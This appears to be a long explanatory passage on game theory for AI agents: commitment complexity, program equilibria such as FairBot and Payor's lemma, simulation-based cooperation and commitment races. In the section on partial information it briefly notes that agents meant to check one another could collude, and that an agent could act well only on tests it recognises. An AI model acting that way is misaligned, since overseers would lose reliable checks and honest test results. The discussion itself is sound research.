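A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

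A game has *perfect information* if each party knows all earlier moves when it acts. A game with simultaneous choices, like the pool, has imperfect information. The results below come from Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach and from earlier work they list.

| Contracts | Information | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | Perfect | Time proportional to m |
| 1 or 2 | Perfect | Time O(mℓ) |
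| 3 | Perfect | In NP, and conjectured to be NP-complete |
| 1 | Imperfect | NP-complete with three parties |
| k | Imperfect | Σ_k^P-hard with k + 2 parties |
| No limit | Perfect | PSPACE-hard |

These results assume that no party randomises. If a leader may randomise, finding its best commitment is NP-complete, even with one contract and perfect information.

The proof for one contract with imperfect information turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to set the switches of an electronic circuit so that its output is on. One party sets the switches through its contract, and the preferences of two others make them behave like the circuit's logic gates. The contract holder gets its good payoff only if its setting solves the puzzle, so a fast way to find the best contract would also solve every such puzzle quickly. With k contracts, some contract holders want the output on and others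 want it off. Each has to anticipate those who commit after it, which produces the k layers of Σ_k^P.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also note that deploying a contract first is never a disadvantage, since a party can always deploy an empty one. Parties may therefore be tempted to commit before reasoning at all about how the others will respond.

### Several followers instead of one

Even a single leader has a harder task when it has several followers, because it has to predict a game among them. Suppose three of the ten agents in the pool bind themselves to contribute only if all nine others do. The other seven choose freely and simultaneously. If all seven contribute, everyone gets 3. If one follower withheld, it would keep its own unit, but the three leaders would also withhold, leaving six contributors and giving it 2.8. All seven contributing is therefore an equilibrium. With only two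 leaders, full contribution would not be an equilibrium, because a lone withholder would get 3.1. But with three leaders, all seven withholding is also an equilibrium, as it was for the two uncommitted agents in the first section, and the leaders can't tell from the payoffs alone which equilibrium the followers will reach.

Researchers often assume that the followers settle on the equilibrium the leader likes best. This removes the uncertainty, but the leader still has to find that equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that with two parties the leader can do this quickly, even if it may randomise. For each action of the follower, the leader finds the best commitment that makes the follower willing to take that action, and then it picks the best of these commitments. Finding each one means solving a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted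 sums and which computers can solve efficiently. They also proved that the leader's problem is NP-hard with three parties.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) reports that finding an equilibrium without commitment is already hard for two parties. The problem is PPAD-hard, where PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known fast way to find it. With one follower, commitment therefore makes the calculation easier, because the leader fixes its own strategy and only has to find the follower's best reply. This advantage disappears when a second follower joins.

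Leaders with simple strategies face this difficulty too. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) considers a leader that can also promise payments depending on the outcome. With three parties, finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard even if it has only one action and decides only whom to pay and when. In the proof, the two followers pick points in a network, and the leader does well only if their choices reveal a particular pattern of links that is itself NP-hard to find.

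*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) points out that when parties commit in sequence, the leader has to consider both how the next party will respond and how that party will try to influence those after it. The paper shows that in three-party repeated games, even getting close to the leader's best payoff is computationally hard, so settling for a nearly optimal commitment doesn't reliably avoid the problem.

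### Sending each follower a recommendation

Conitzer and Korzhyk found that the calculation becomes easy again if the leader can send private recommendations. The leader publishes a probability for every possible outcome and draws one at random. It then tells each follower that follower's part and plays its own. This is a commitment to a *correlated strategy*, so called because the parties' actions can depend on the same random draw. The leader must choose the probabilities so that no follower, knowing only its own recommendation, expects to gain by ignoring it.

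Their example has a wildlife manager, a lion and a photographer. The manager chooses between two open places, A and B. The lion can go to either or hide, and the photographer can go to either or stay at home. The manager gets 2 for being where the lion is, 1 if the lion is at the other open place and 0 if it hides. The lion gets 1 if it avoids people and 0 otherwise. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for a wasted trip.

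The manager's best plan is to toss a coin to decide whether she goes to A or B, tell the lion to go to the other place, and tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion is safe if it obeys. The photographer has an even chance of finding the lion, so a trip is worth 1 on average, the same as staying at home. The manager gets 1. Without private recommendations, the most she could get is 0.5, by committing to one place, because the lion can't appear at the other place more than half the time without attracting the photographer. The manager needs the commitment because, once the lion has come out, she would rather go to it.

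The leader can find the best such plan by solving a linear program, in time polynomial in the size of the input. For ten agents with two actions each, the program has 1,024 unknown probabilities and 18 conditions to keep the nine followers obedient, which a computer can handle easily. But the input includes payoffs for every outcome, and thirty such agents have over a billion possible outcomes. For games played over several moves, *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) gives fast algorithms for commitment with recommendations, called correlated commitment, in many cases where ordinary commitment is NP-hard.

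An easy calculation can still give a poor result. In the pool, an agent told to contribute gains 0.7 by withholding, whatever the others do, so no recommendation to contribute will work. Under this method, the leader does best by withholding too. The followers would contribute only if they faced a consequence for disobeying, and a recommendation does not provide one.

Conitzer and Korzhyk mention an extension that does change the result, in which a group of parties can commit jointly. The calculation then no longer needs the conditions that keep those parties obedient. When all ten agents commit together, no such conditions remain, and the problem is to find the outcome with the largest total, which is 30 in the pool. A mediator simplifies the reasoning in the same way for the agents who delegate to it.

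### How much the parties have to tell one another

These calculations assume that someone knows everyone's payoffs, but AI agents that work for different owners may each know only their own. Computer scientists study this case using *communication complexity*, the number of bits the parties must exchange to reach an answer when each can do unlimited computation privately.

Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, proved that n parties with two actions each may need to exchange on the order of 2^n bits to reach an equilibrium, whether or not they randomise. For parties that don't randomise, the proof divides them into two teams. Each team has a private list of the joint actions it likes, and the payoffs are set so that an equilibrium exists only if some joint action is on both lists. There are 2^n possible entries, and in the worst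 case the teams need that many bits to find out whether their lists overlap.

Hart and Mansour also considered games in which a fair coin decides, for each combination of the others' actions, which of a party's two actions is better. The average number of bits needed to find an equilibrium in which no party randomises, or to establish that there is none, still grows as 2^n, so the problem is not limited to a few contrived games. But these games have no structure, since knowing what a party wants in one situation doesn't help predict what it wants in another.

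The parties can reach a *correlated equilibrium* with far less communication. In such an equilibrium, everyone, including the party that would otherwise lead, is willing to follow private recommendations drawn from a known distribution. Hart and Mansour describe a procedure in which each party runs the same algorithm on its own machine. At each step, the algorithm produces a trial set of strategies, and each party announces what it would expect to earn from them. The number of bits sent grows only as a power of n and of the length of the payoff figures. Each party may still have to do a lot of private computing, because a party with an unstructured payoff table has to average over 2^n entries for each announcement.

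For ten agents, 2^n bits is only about a thousand, which is a short message. For thirty agents it is about a billion bits, and for fifty about a million billion. This result therefore matters little for a working group of ten, but an open market with hundreds of agents could not rely on unstructured bargaining to reach an equilibrium.

### How far real agreements escape the worst case

Nearly all of these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that some games are hard to solve, but an agreement among ten agents may not be. For example, the proof of PSPACE-hardness turns network colouring into a game and needs six contract holders for every link in the network. Ten agents are enough for only one link, and a network with one link is easy to colour. For games with perfect information and exactly ten contracts, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove neither that a fast algorithm exists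 nor that the problem is hard.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium instead of an exact one does not, in general, stop the required communication from growing exponentially with the number of agents, n. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) proves this even when most agents may fall slightly short of their best reply and a small fraction may do anything at all. Agents that know only their own payoffs and learn by repeated play would therefore need exponentially many rounds. But the bound is 2^(εn) bits, where ε is a small constant that also measures the allowed error. If ε were 0.01, the bound for ten agents would be about one bit, so the theorem gives little reason to expect heavy communication in a group that small.

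The structure of particular games is a better reason for optimism, because researchers have solved some games with many contracts by hand. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) studies vendors who set prices and can all deploy contracts. It gives a contract for the first vendor and proves that deploying it, with all the other vendors complying, is an equilibrium, although the same strategies are not an equilibrium without contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach report a similar result from their earlier work on users who pay to have transactions included in a blockchain's next batch. The first user to commit gets its transaction included for free and makes the rest enter a lottery for the remaining space. All the users gain, and whoever assembles the batch loses.

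Conitzer and Korzhyk's experiments also suggest that the kind of game matters as much as the number of parties. For each of several families of games, they generated 50 games with ten actions per party and checked whether the best recommendations gave a follower any information about what the others would do. If not, the leader had no need to correlate the followers' actions. This was true in 16 per cent of games with random payoffs and three parties, and in 2 per cent of those with four. It was true in every game where everyone's result depends on the lowest effort in the group, whatever the number of parties. Many shared projects resemble these lowest-effort games more closely than they resemble games with random payoffs.

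Agents can also avoid much of the search if one of them proposes an outcome, because checking an equilibrium is far easier than finding one. Each agent uses its own payoffs to report whether it would gain by departing from the proposal, so ten agents need to send only one bit each. Even a contract that depends on other contracts can be simple to apply. Landis and Schwartzbach note that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, but a leader can avoid needing one by naming one exact contract and treating any other as a refusal.

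These shortcuts work best when nobody gains by making the game complicated. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two published escrow schemes, which are meant to hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, a seller who can commit first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive and lose a deposit. The other is safe, meaning that its equilibrium is the same whether or not the parties can deploy contracts. Determining whether a game is safe is PSPACE-hard in general, though a fast method exists for two parties with perfect information. Landis and Schwartzbach also proved that a game that is safe when k parties can commit, in any order, is safe when fewer can. A designer who has checked the pool with all ten agents able to deploy contracts therefore doesn't need to check it again for nine.

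## Programs that read one another before acting

An agent that acts through a program can make its action depend on the text of other agents' programs, as well as on what those agents do or which contracts they deploy. In what game theorists call a *program game*, each party submits a program that receives the source code of all the others and then outputs an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs where no party would gain by changing only its own program. The theory assumes that the code each program reads is the code that runs, which attestation or something like it would have to guarantee.

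### Tennenholtz's theorem

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) built on John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare. He proved a *folk theorem*, game theorists' name for a result that equilibria can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including cooperative ones. Under his theorem, a program equilibrium can produce a given set of payoffs if and only if they are feasible (some combination of strategies produces them) and give each party at least its *minimax* payoff. A party's minimax payoff is the most it can get when all the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible.

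According to Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Tennenholtz's model had two players and programs without loops, so every program always finished. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states the theorem for any number of players, with similar limits on the programs.

In the ten-agent pool, the other nine agents can hurt an agent most by withholding their units. The agent can then keep its own unit, so its minimax payoff is 1. Full contribution gives everyone 3, so it is possible in equilibrium. Any outcome with at least four contributors is also possible, because each contributor gets at least 1.2, and the outcome in which nobody contributes is possible too. Together, these outcomes make up 849 of the 1,024 combinations of actions. The theorem shows that reading code makes cooperation possible, but it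 doesn't determine which of these outcomes the ten operators' programs should aim for.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program, which the ten agents published in the second section, cooperates only if all the other programs are identical to it. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call it CliqueBot and trace it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, well before Tennenholtz's. If all ten agents in the pool submit it, each gets 3. If one agent submits anything else, the other nine withhold and it gets at most 1, so no agent gains by switching. Checking that the programs are identical takes a computer almost no time.

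The program can't distinguish a harmless change from a hostile one. Suppose one of ten operators adds a comment to its copy, which has no effect on what the program does. The altered copy no longer matches the other nine, so all ten programs withhold, and everyone's payoff falls from 3 to 1. If each operator independently has a 1 per cent chance of making such a change, the chance that all the programs match is 98 per cent with two operators, 90 per cent with ten and only 37 per cent with a hundred. Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula, so the two would have defected against each other.

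Making the program less strict doesn't solve this. A program that needed only eight matches out of nine would tolerate one mismatch, but it would also let one operator free-ride, like the contract that needed only nine deposits. The programs could instead carry a list of acceptable variants, but LaVictoire and colleagues point out that the programmers would then have to anticipate one another's versions. A better program would check what the other programs do rather than whether their text matches.

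### Cooperating on the basis of a proof

LaVictoire and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also describe how programs behave. If the proof system is *sound*, meaning it proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

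Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. This result is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what would happen in a version of this case. Around 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

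The reason is *Löb's theorem*, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if x is provable, then x is true", then it can prove x. Let x be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Their code makes them cooperate if they find a proof of x, so the system can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove x, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. Two FairBots written in different programming languages can also cooperate this way, because the argument depends only on what the programs do.

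This kind of reasoning can also lead to defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. It seems more generous than FairBot, but when two copies meet and can search far enough for proofs, Löb's theorem applies to the statement that both defect. Each therefore proves that the other will defect, and both defect.

### One statement about the whole group

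A short result by James Payor gives a simpler argument for groups of more than two agents. Suppose ten agents are each deciding whether to contribute. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls the group *trustworthy* if a proof that everyone will contribute would ensure that everyone does. A group could fail this test if one member would withhold even after proving that everyone contributes.

By Payor's lemma, if we can prove that everyone contributes when the group is provably trustworthy, then we can prove unconditionally that everyone contributes. In symbols, a proof of □(□x → x) → x yields a proof of x, where x is "everyone contributes" and □x means "x is provable". The lemma's proof has six steps.

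1. If everyone contributes, the group is trustworthy, because everyone contributes whether or not there is a proof.
2. So if it is provable that everyone contributes, it is also provable that the group is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, if the group is provably trustworthy, everyone contributes.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if it is provable that everyone contributes, then everyone does. This is the definition of trustworthy, so the group is trustworthy.
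5. Step 4 was itself a proof, so the group is provably trustworthy.
6. By steps 3 and 5, everyone contributes.

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Andrew Critch used the lemma to design programs for a group. Each agent contributes if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. If all ten can prove it, all ten contribute, which is the assumption in step 3. It follows that everyone contributes. Critch states the theorem for three agents, but the same argument works for ten. Each agent may use its own proof system as long as it extends Peano arithmetic.

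In a group of ten, each agent could instead try to prove nine separate predictions, one about each of the others, for a total of 90. This also leads to cooperation, but the proof is much longer because what A can prove about B depends on what B can prove about C, and so on around the group. In Critch's design, all ten agents try to prove the same sentence, so one could find a proof in Peano arithmetic and send it to the other nine, which would only have to check it. Critch estimates that the argument takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

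A free-rider cannot exploit a group whose members withhold whenever they find no proof. Suppose one agent submits a program that always withholds. Then x is false, and a sound system can't prove it. By Löb's theorem, a proof that the group is trustworthy would lead to a proof of x, so the group can't be proved trustworthy either. The other nine withhold, and the free-rider gets 1 instead of 3. Adding a comment to a program doesn't affect the outcome, because it doesn't change what the program does.

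### Why proofs are hard to use

Someone still has to establish the assumption in step 3 from the ten actual programs, which means reading all of them. If one program changes, the old proof may no longer apply. One program that nobody can analyse is enough to stop all ten from contributing, even if that program would have contributed. This is a serious problem for agents built on language models because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that language models estimate what the other side's code will do instead of proving it formally, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in program games. But an estimate can be wrong, so it doesn't protect an agent from exploitation the way a proof does.

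Payor's lemma also sets no limit on proof length, whereas a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only consider proofs up to a fixed length. Two FairBots of this kind still cooperate if the limit is high enough. For a wider range of programs, the result requires the limit to grow with the length of the opponent's code. These results are for two agents.

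A high limit can make the search very slow if the program searches blindly. Trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^100 strings of only 50 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs need not search in that order. If the programmers have them check a known proof first, both programs can finish in a fraction of a second. This works best when the operators have prepared for one another, which brings back some of the coordination that proofs were supposed to make unnecessary.

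The outcome can be hard to determine even when both programs are short and public. In 2022, Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when a program that defects unless it proves cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it proves defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for a specific proof system. The researchers designed the system so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. Since the program that requires a proof of cooperation can't be exploited, it defects and the other cooperates. The researchers checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Their framework covers only two players.

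### Running the other programs instead

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. If both programs do this, neither finishes, because A runs B, which runs A, and so on. Oesterheld (2018) solved this problem for two players in *Robust program equilibrium*. His program cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and the result passes back up the chain. He compares the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

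If e is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average. Two such programs always cooperate and get 2 each in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. A program that always defects gets 3 in the 10 per cent of cases where its opponent cooperates outright and 1 in the rest, or 1.2 on average. Neither party has to understand the other program's code, so the method can work on a neural network, provided that each party can run the other's program.

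Suppose each program contributes outright with probability e and otherwise simulates all the others. A program in a group of n then starts (n − 1)(1 − e) simulations on average, and each simulated program starts the same average number.

| Agents | Average simulations started by each program if e = 0.1 | Values of e for which the programs are certain to halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | any above 0 |
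| 3 | 1.8 | at least 1/2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | at least 3/4 |
| 10 | 8.1 | at least 8/9 |

If the average is above 1, the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues show that with three agents and e below 1/2, the probability of halting is at most e/(1 − e), which is one in nine when e is 0.1. To keep the average at or below 1, e must be at least (n − 2)/(n − 1). At exactly that value, the programs are certain to halt, but their average running time is infinite.

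A high e makes free-riding attractive, because agents that contribute outright do so without checking on anyone. Suppose the ten agents in the pool set e to 8/9 and, when they do simulate, contribute only if all the others contribute. If one agent always withholds, on average eight of the other nine still contribute. The withholding agent gets 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Withholding stops paying more only if e is at most 0.74, but ensuring halting requires e to be at least 8/9, so no value of e meets both requirements. For n agents, the requirements are compatible only if the pool's multiplier r is at least n/2, which for ten agents means 5 rather than 3.

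### Simulating one agent at random

In some games, programs can avoid this with little computation. Cooper and colleagues show that in a three-player dilemma, each program can pick one other program at random, simulate it and copy its action. No program starts more than one simulation, so the chain ends as it does with two players. In their example, cooperation is an equilibrium if e is at most 1/3.

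Suppose one agent in the ten-agent pool, the free-rider, always withholds, and let p be the probability that each of the other nine withholds. Each of the nine simulates another agent with probability 1 − e. It picks the free-rider one time in nine and otherwise picks an agent that withholds with probability p. So p = (1 − e)(1/9 + 8p/9), which gives p = (1 − e)/(1 + 8e). If e is 0.1, p is one half, and the free-rider gets 1 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 2.35, less than the 3 it would get if all ten contributed. Withholding leaves the free-rider worse off as long as e is below about 0.24. When e is 0.1, each agent needs nine simulations on average.

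This works in the pool because an agent doesn't need to know who withheld first. It can punish only by withholding, which hurts everyone equally. Cooper and colleagues constructed a three-player game in which the punishment has to target the right player. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, or punish either Player 2 or Player 3 by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other.

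| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6, 6, 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 11, 3 |
| Punishes 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 8, 6 |
| Punishes 2 | Defects | Defects | 0, 5, 11 |

Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. Player 1's punishment takes back only 3, so player 3 must also defect to make player 2 worse off than before. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and finds that it defects, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was retaliating against player 3. If player 1 punishes the wrong player, it rewards the one that defected first.

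### Coordinating the simulations with shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues' solution lets each program simulate all the others and still be certain to halt. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1.

1. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e. This count, T, is its depth.
2. If T is 0, the program contributes.
3. Otherwise, it runs all ten programs, including itself, on the list with the first number removed. It does this again with the first two numbers removed, and so on until it has removed the first T. The simulated programs therefore have depths T − 1, T − 2 and so on down to 0.
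4. It treats the results as a record of T earlier rounds, starting with depth 0. It contributes if nobody withheld in any of them, and otherwise withholds.

The process halts because every simulation has a lower depth than the program that started it. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, since a random list with its beginning removed looks like any other random list. It is in the same position as a player who never knows which round of a repeated game will be the last, because the game ends with probability e after each round.

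An agent that always withholds gets 3.7 when T is 0, because the others contribute without checking. When T is higher, the others find that it withheld in an earlier round and withhold too, so it gets 1. If e is 0.1, it gets 1.27 on average. Withholding is unprofitable for any e below 0.74. The programs also no longer need a high e to halt.

In the three-player game, the record also shows who defected first, so Player 1 can punish that player while the other player responds to the defection by defecting too. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that programs of this kind, with any number of players, can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax payoff. Because the players share random numbers, these include payoffs from outcomes chosen by a joint lottery. In the pool, for example, the lottery could pick a different agent each time to keep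 its unit while the other nine contribute.

The programs may also have private random numbers, but the design discourages their use. If a simulated program uses them, the simulator records that fact instead of the program's action, and the other programs can treat this as a reason to punish. A language model's output normally depends on random draws, so an agent built on one would need to take those draws from the shared list.

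### How much computation this takes

Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs halt, but also that for small e the average running time is infinite unless the programs store and reuse results. The following count is derived from the algorithm and does not come from their paper.

Let R(T) be the number of program runs needed at depth T, including the program's own. At depth 0 there is one run. At depth T, the program runs all n programs at each depth from 0 to T − 1, so

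R(T) = 1 + n × (R(0) + R(1) + … + R(T − 1)).

Each extra level multiplies the total by n + 1, which gives R(T) = (n + 1)^T. But most of these runs are duplicates, because there are only n different programs to simulate at each of T depths. A program that stores its results needs about nT runs.

| Depth T, with ten agents | Runs if nothing is stored | Simulations if results are reused |
|---|---|---|
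| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 30 |
| 9 | about 2.4 billion | 90 |

If e is 0.1, the average depth is 9. If each simulation took one second, the agent would need about 75 years without stored results and a minute and a half with them. With stored results, adding an eleventh agent at depth 9 would require only nine more simulations.

### What happens without shared random numbers

If each program has a private list, the programs end up at different depths. One may look back nine rounds while another doesn't look back at all. They still halt, but they are no longer guaranteed to respond to a defection together.

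This makes no difference in the pool, because each agent's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each agent's action. The average payoff therefore depends only on how often each agent contributes. Cooper and colleagues prove that their folk theorem still holds for games with this property if the payoffs don't require a joint lottery. Their three-player game also has this property, and cooperation is an equilibrium in that game if e is below 1/6.

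Cooper and colleagues' counterexample has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who tries to take more than a fair share gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. A pirate who expects both to hire lawyers therefore does better by cooperating. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time, in a way that the others can detect only by simulation. If the others use private random numbers, each detects the defection at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other. Both therefore respond in at most nine cases out of sixteen. The first pirate gets at least 10.66 on average, so cooperation by all three is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no programs that learn about one another only by simulation can sustain this cooperation. Tennenholtz's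 copy-matching programs can, because they read the other programs' text and detect any change with certainty.

Running more simulations can help in some games. In another of their examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and can keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns $4, player 2 can keep everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25, more than the $2 it gets by always returning $4. If player 1 simulates twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if player 2 returns $4 both times, player 2 can no longer earn more by sometimes keeping everything.

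The operators may also be able to create a shared list themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each operator put a random string of digits, or seed, in its program. The programs then combine the seeds and generate the list from the result. One randomly chosen seed is enough to make the combination random, as long as no operator can see the others' seeds before fixing its own. But a finite seed can produce only a limited number of lists, so the depth has a maximum. A program that could detect it was at that depth could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. The researchers expect that long seeds would make this impractical to exploit, but leave the details to later work.

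### When a program can see only part of another

In the cases covered so far, each program can read or run all the others. Agents from competing companies are likely to know much less about each other, perhaps only which family of models the other agent belongs to or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it faces, instead of the opponent's code.

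Partial information about another player's program can be worthless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that takes a different action but looks the same to the other player. Then, provably, every outcome of a program equilibrium without randomisation is already an equilibrium of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Similarly, knowing that an agent runs on a particular company's model doesn't help if the model can be instructed either to cooperate or to defect.

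In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency let programs sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when more successful programs became more common over time. The researchers point out that this is not always desirable, since AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work could use the same transparency to collude.

Test questions provide some information, but an agent can behave well on the questions it expects and differently elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters such behaviour only if the agent can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction. Cooper and colleagues' programs meet this condition because the shortened list of random numbers doesn't reveal whether they are being tested. An agent that also reads messages, checks the time or looks up its account balance may have many other ways to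 recognise a test.

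## Who commits first, and what happens when commitments clash

In a program game, all parties submit their programs simultaneously. Real agents can choose when to bind themselves, and in the ten-agent pool an agent can gain by doing so early. Suppose an agent can irrevocably bind itself to withhold, and agents that haven't done so can sign a contract to contribute together. Signing is worthwhile only if at least four agents sign, so the first six agents to bind themselves get 2.2 each, while the last four contribute and get 1.2 each.

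An agent that stops to think may miss one of the six good places. But if seven agents commit before learning what the others have done, only three remain uncommitted, no contract is worth signing, and all ten get 1. Even when this doesn't happen, the group gets a total of 18 instead of 30.

### Why agents might commit before they understand the situation

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this kind of race is a general danger for advanced AI. His four-step argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how the available options came about.

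1. A consequentialist adapts to any commitment it learns about. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve.
2. An agent therefore gains by committing before the others have made up their minds. Clock time matters less than what each agent knows. An agent is late if it has learned of another's commitment before choosing its own.
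3. Thinking longer and learning about the other parties lead to better commitments, but they also make it more likely that the agent will be late.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit sooner than would be best for the group, while it still understands little.

The first step is the easiest to doubt. Kokotajlo accepts that people often resist threats to protect their reputations, since a child who hands over his lunch money can expect the bully to return. He thinks AI systems may have weaker reputational reasons to resist, and that they could make drastic commitments more easily by changing their own code. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big. But in the pool, the last four agents contribute because 1.2 is more than 1, so that race doesn't depend on threats or timidity.

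### Two ideas of a fair split

Agents can clash even if none of them wants to take advantage of the others. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, and the other any demand above the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into a war.

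The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable definitions of a fair deal. The first maximises the product of the parties' gains, while the second gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and A can use all of it but B can use only 50 hours. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most it could use, so A gets about 67 hours and B about 33. If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, each asks only for what it considers fair and thinks the other is trying to force an unfair deal.

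The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a simpler case in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either discovers the clash.

### How the chance of a clash grows

Suppose any two parties' commitments are compatible with probability 0.95, independently of every other pair. A group of n parties has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and all of them must be compatible.

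| Parties | Pairs | Probability that all are compatible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.10 |

For ten agents to reach 0.95 as a group, each pair would have to be compatible with probability 0.999.

Assuming that pairs clash independently makes a large difference. An agent with an extreme demand clashes with every other agent, so clashes are likely to occur together. Suppose each agent is independently either moderate or extreme, and two agents clash if at least one of them is extreme. If each agent is moderate with probability 0.975, a pair is compatible about 95 per cent of the time. All ten agents are then moderate with probability of about 0.77, compared with 0.10 if pairs clashed independently. Agents built on the same model may also share an idea of fairness, which would make clashes even less likely.

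Checking commitments two at a time can miss a clash. If each of ten agents insists on 11 per cent of a resource, there is enough for any nine of them but not for all ten.

These calculations take the demands as given, but agents may demand more or less depending on the rules for reaching agreement. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, model a group that divides a fixed amount. In each round, every party can declare the smallest share it will accept. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and a randomly chosen party then proposes a split. If everyone has to consent, there is always an equilibrium in which each party demands a share it can get only if no other declaration binds. If each declaration has a 50 per cent chance of binding, three parties have a 50 per cent chance of reaching a deal in each round,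 but ten have a chance of only about 1 per cent. There is also an equilibrium without delay if declarations are likely enough to bind, but the required probability rises with the number of parties.

In that model, requiring the consent of all but one party eliminates the delay. The proposer leaves out whoever demands the most, so the parties compete to demand less. This works because the party left out gets nothing. In the pool, the party left out keeps its unit and collects 3.7, so it would gain from holding out under the same rule.

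Requiring unanimity also protects parties from deals that harm them. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) reports on 12 games in which agents running GPT-4.1 had conflicting interests. Under majority voting, the agents passed 15 harmful deals, all of which would have failed if three votes had been required and no votes had changed. But under unanimity, they put the available compromise to a final vote in only 2 of 24 cases. With so few games, this is weak evidence about how often vetoes block good agreements.

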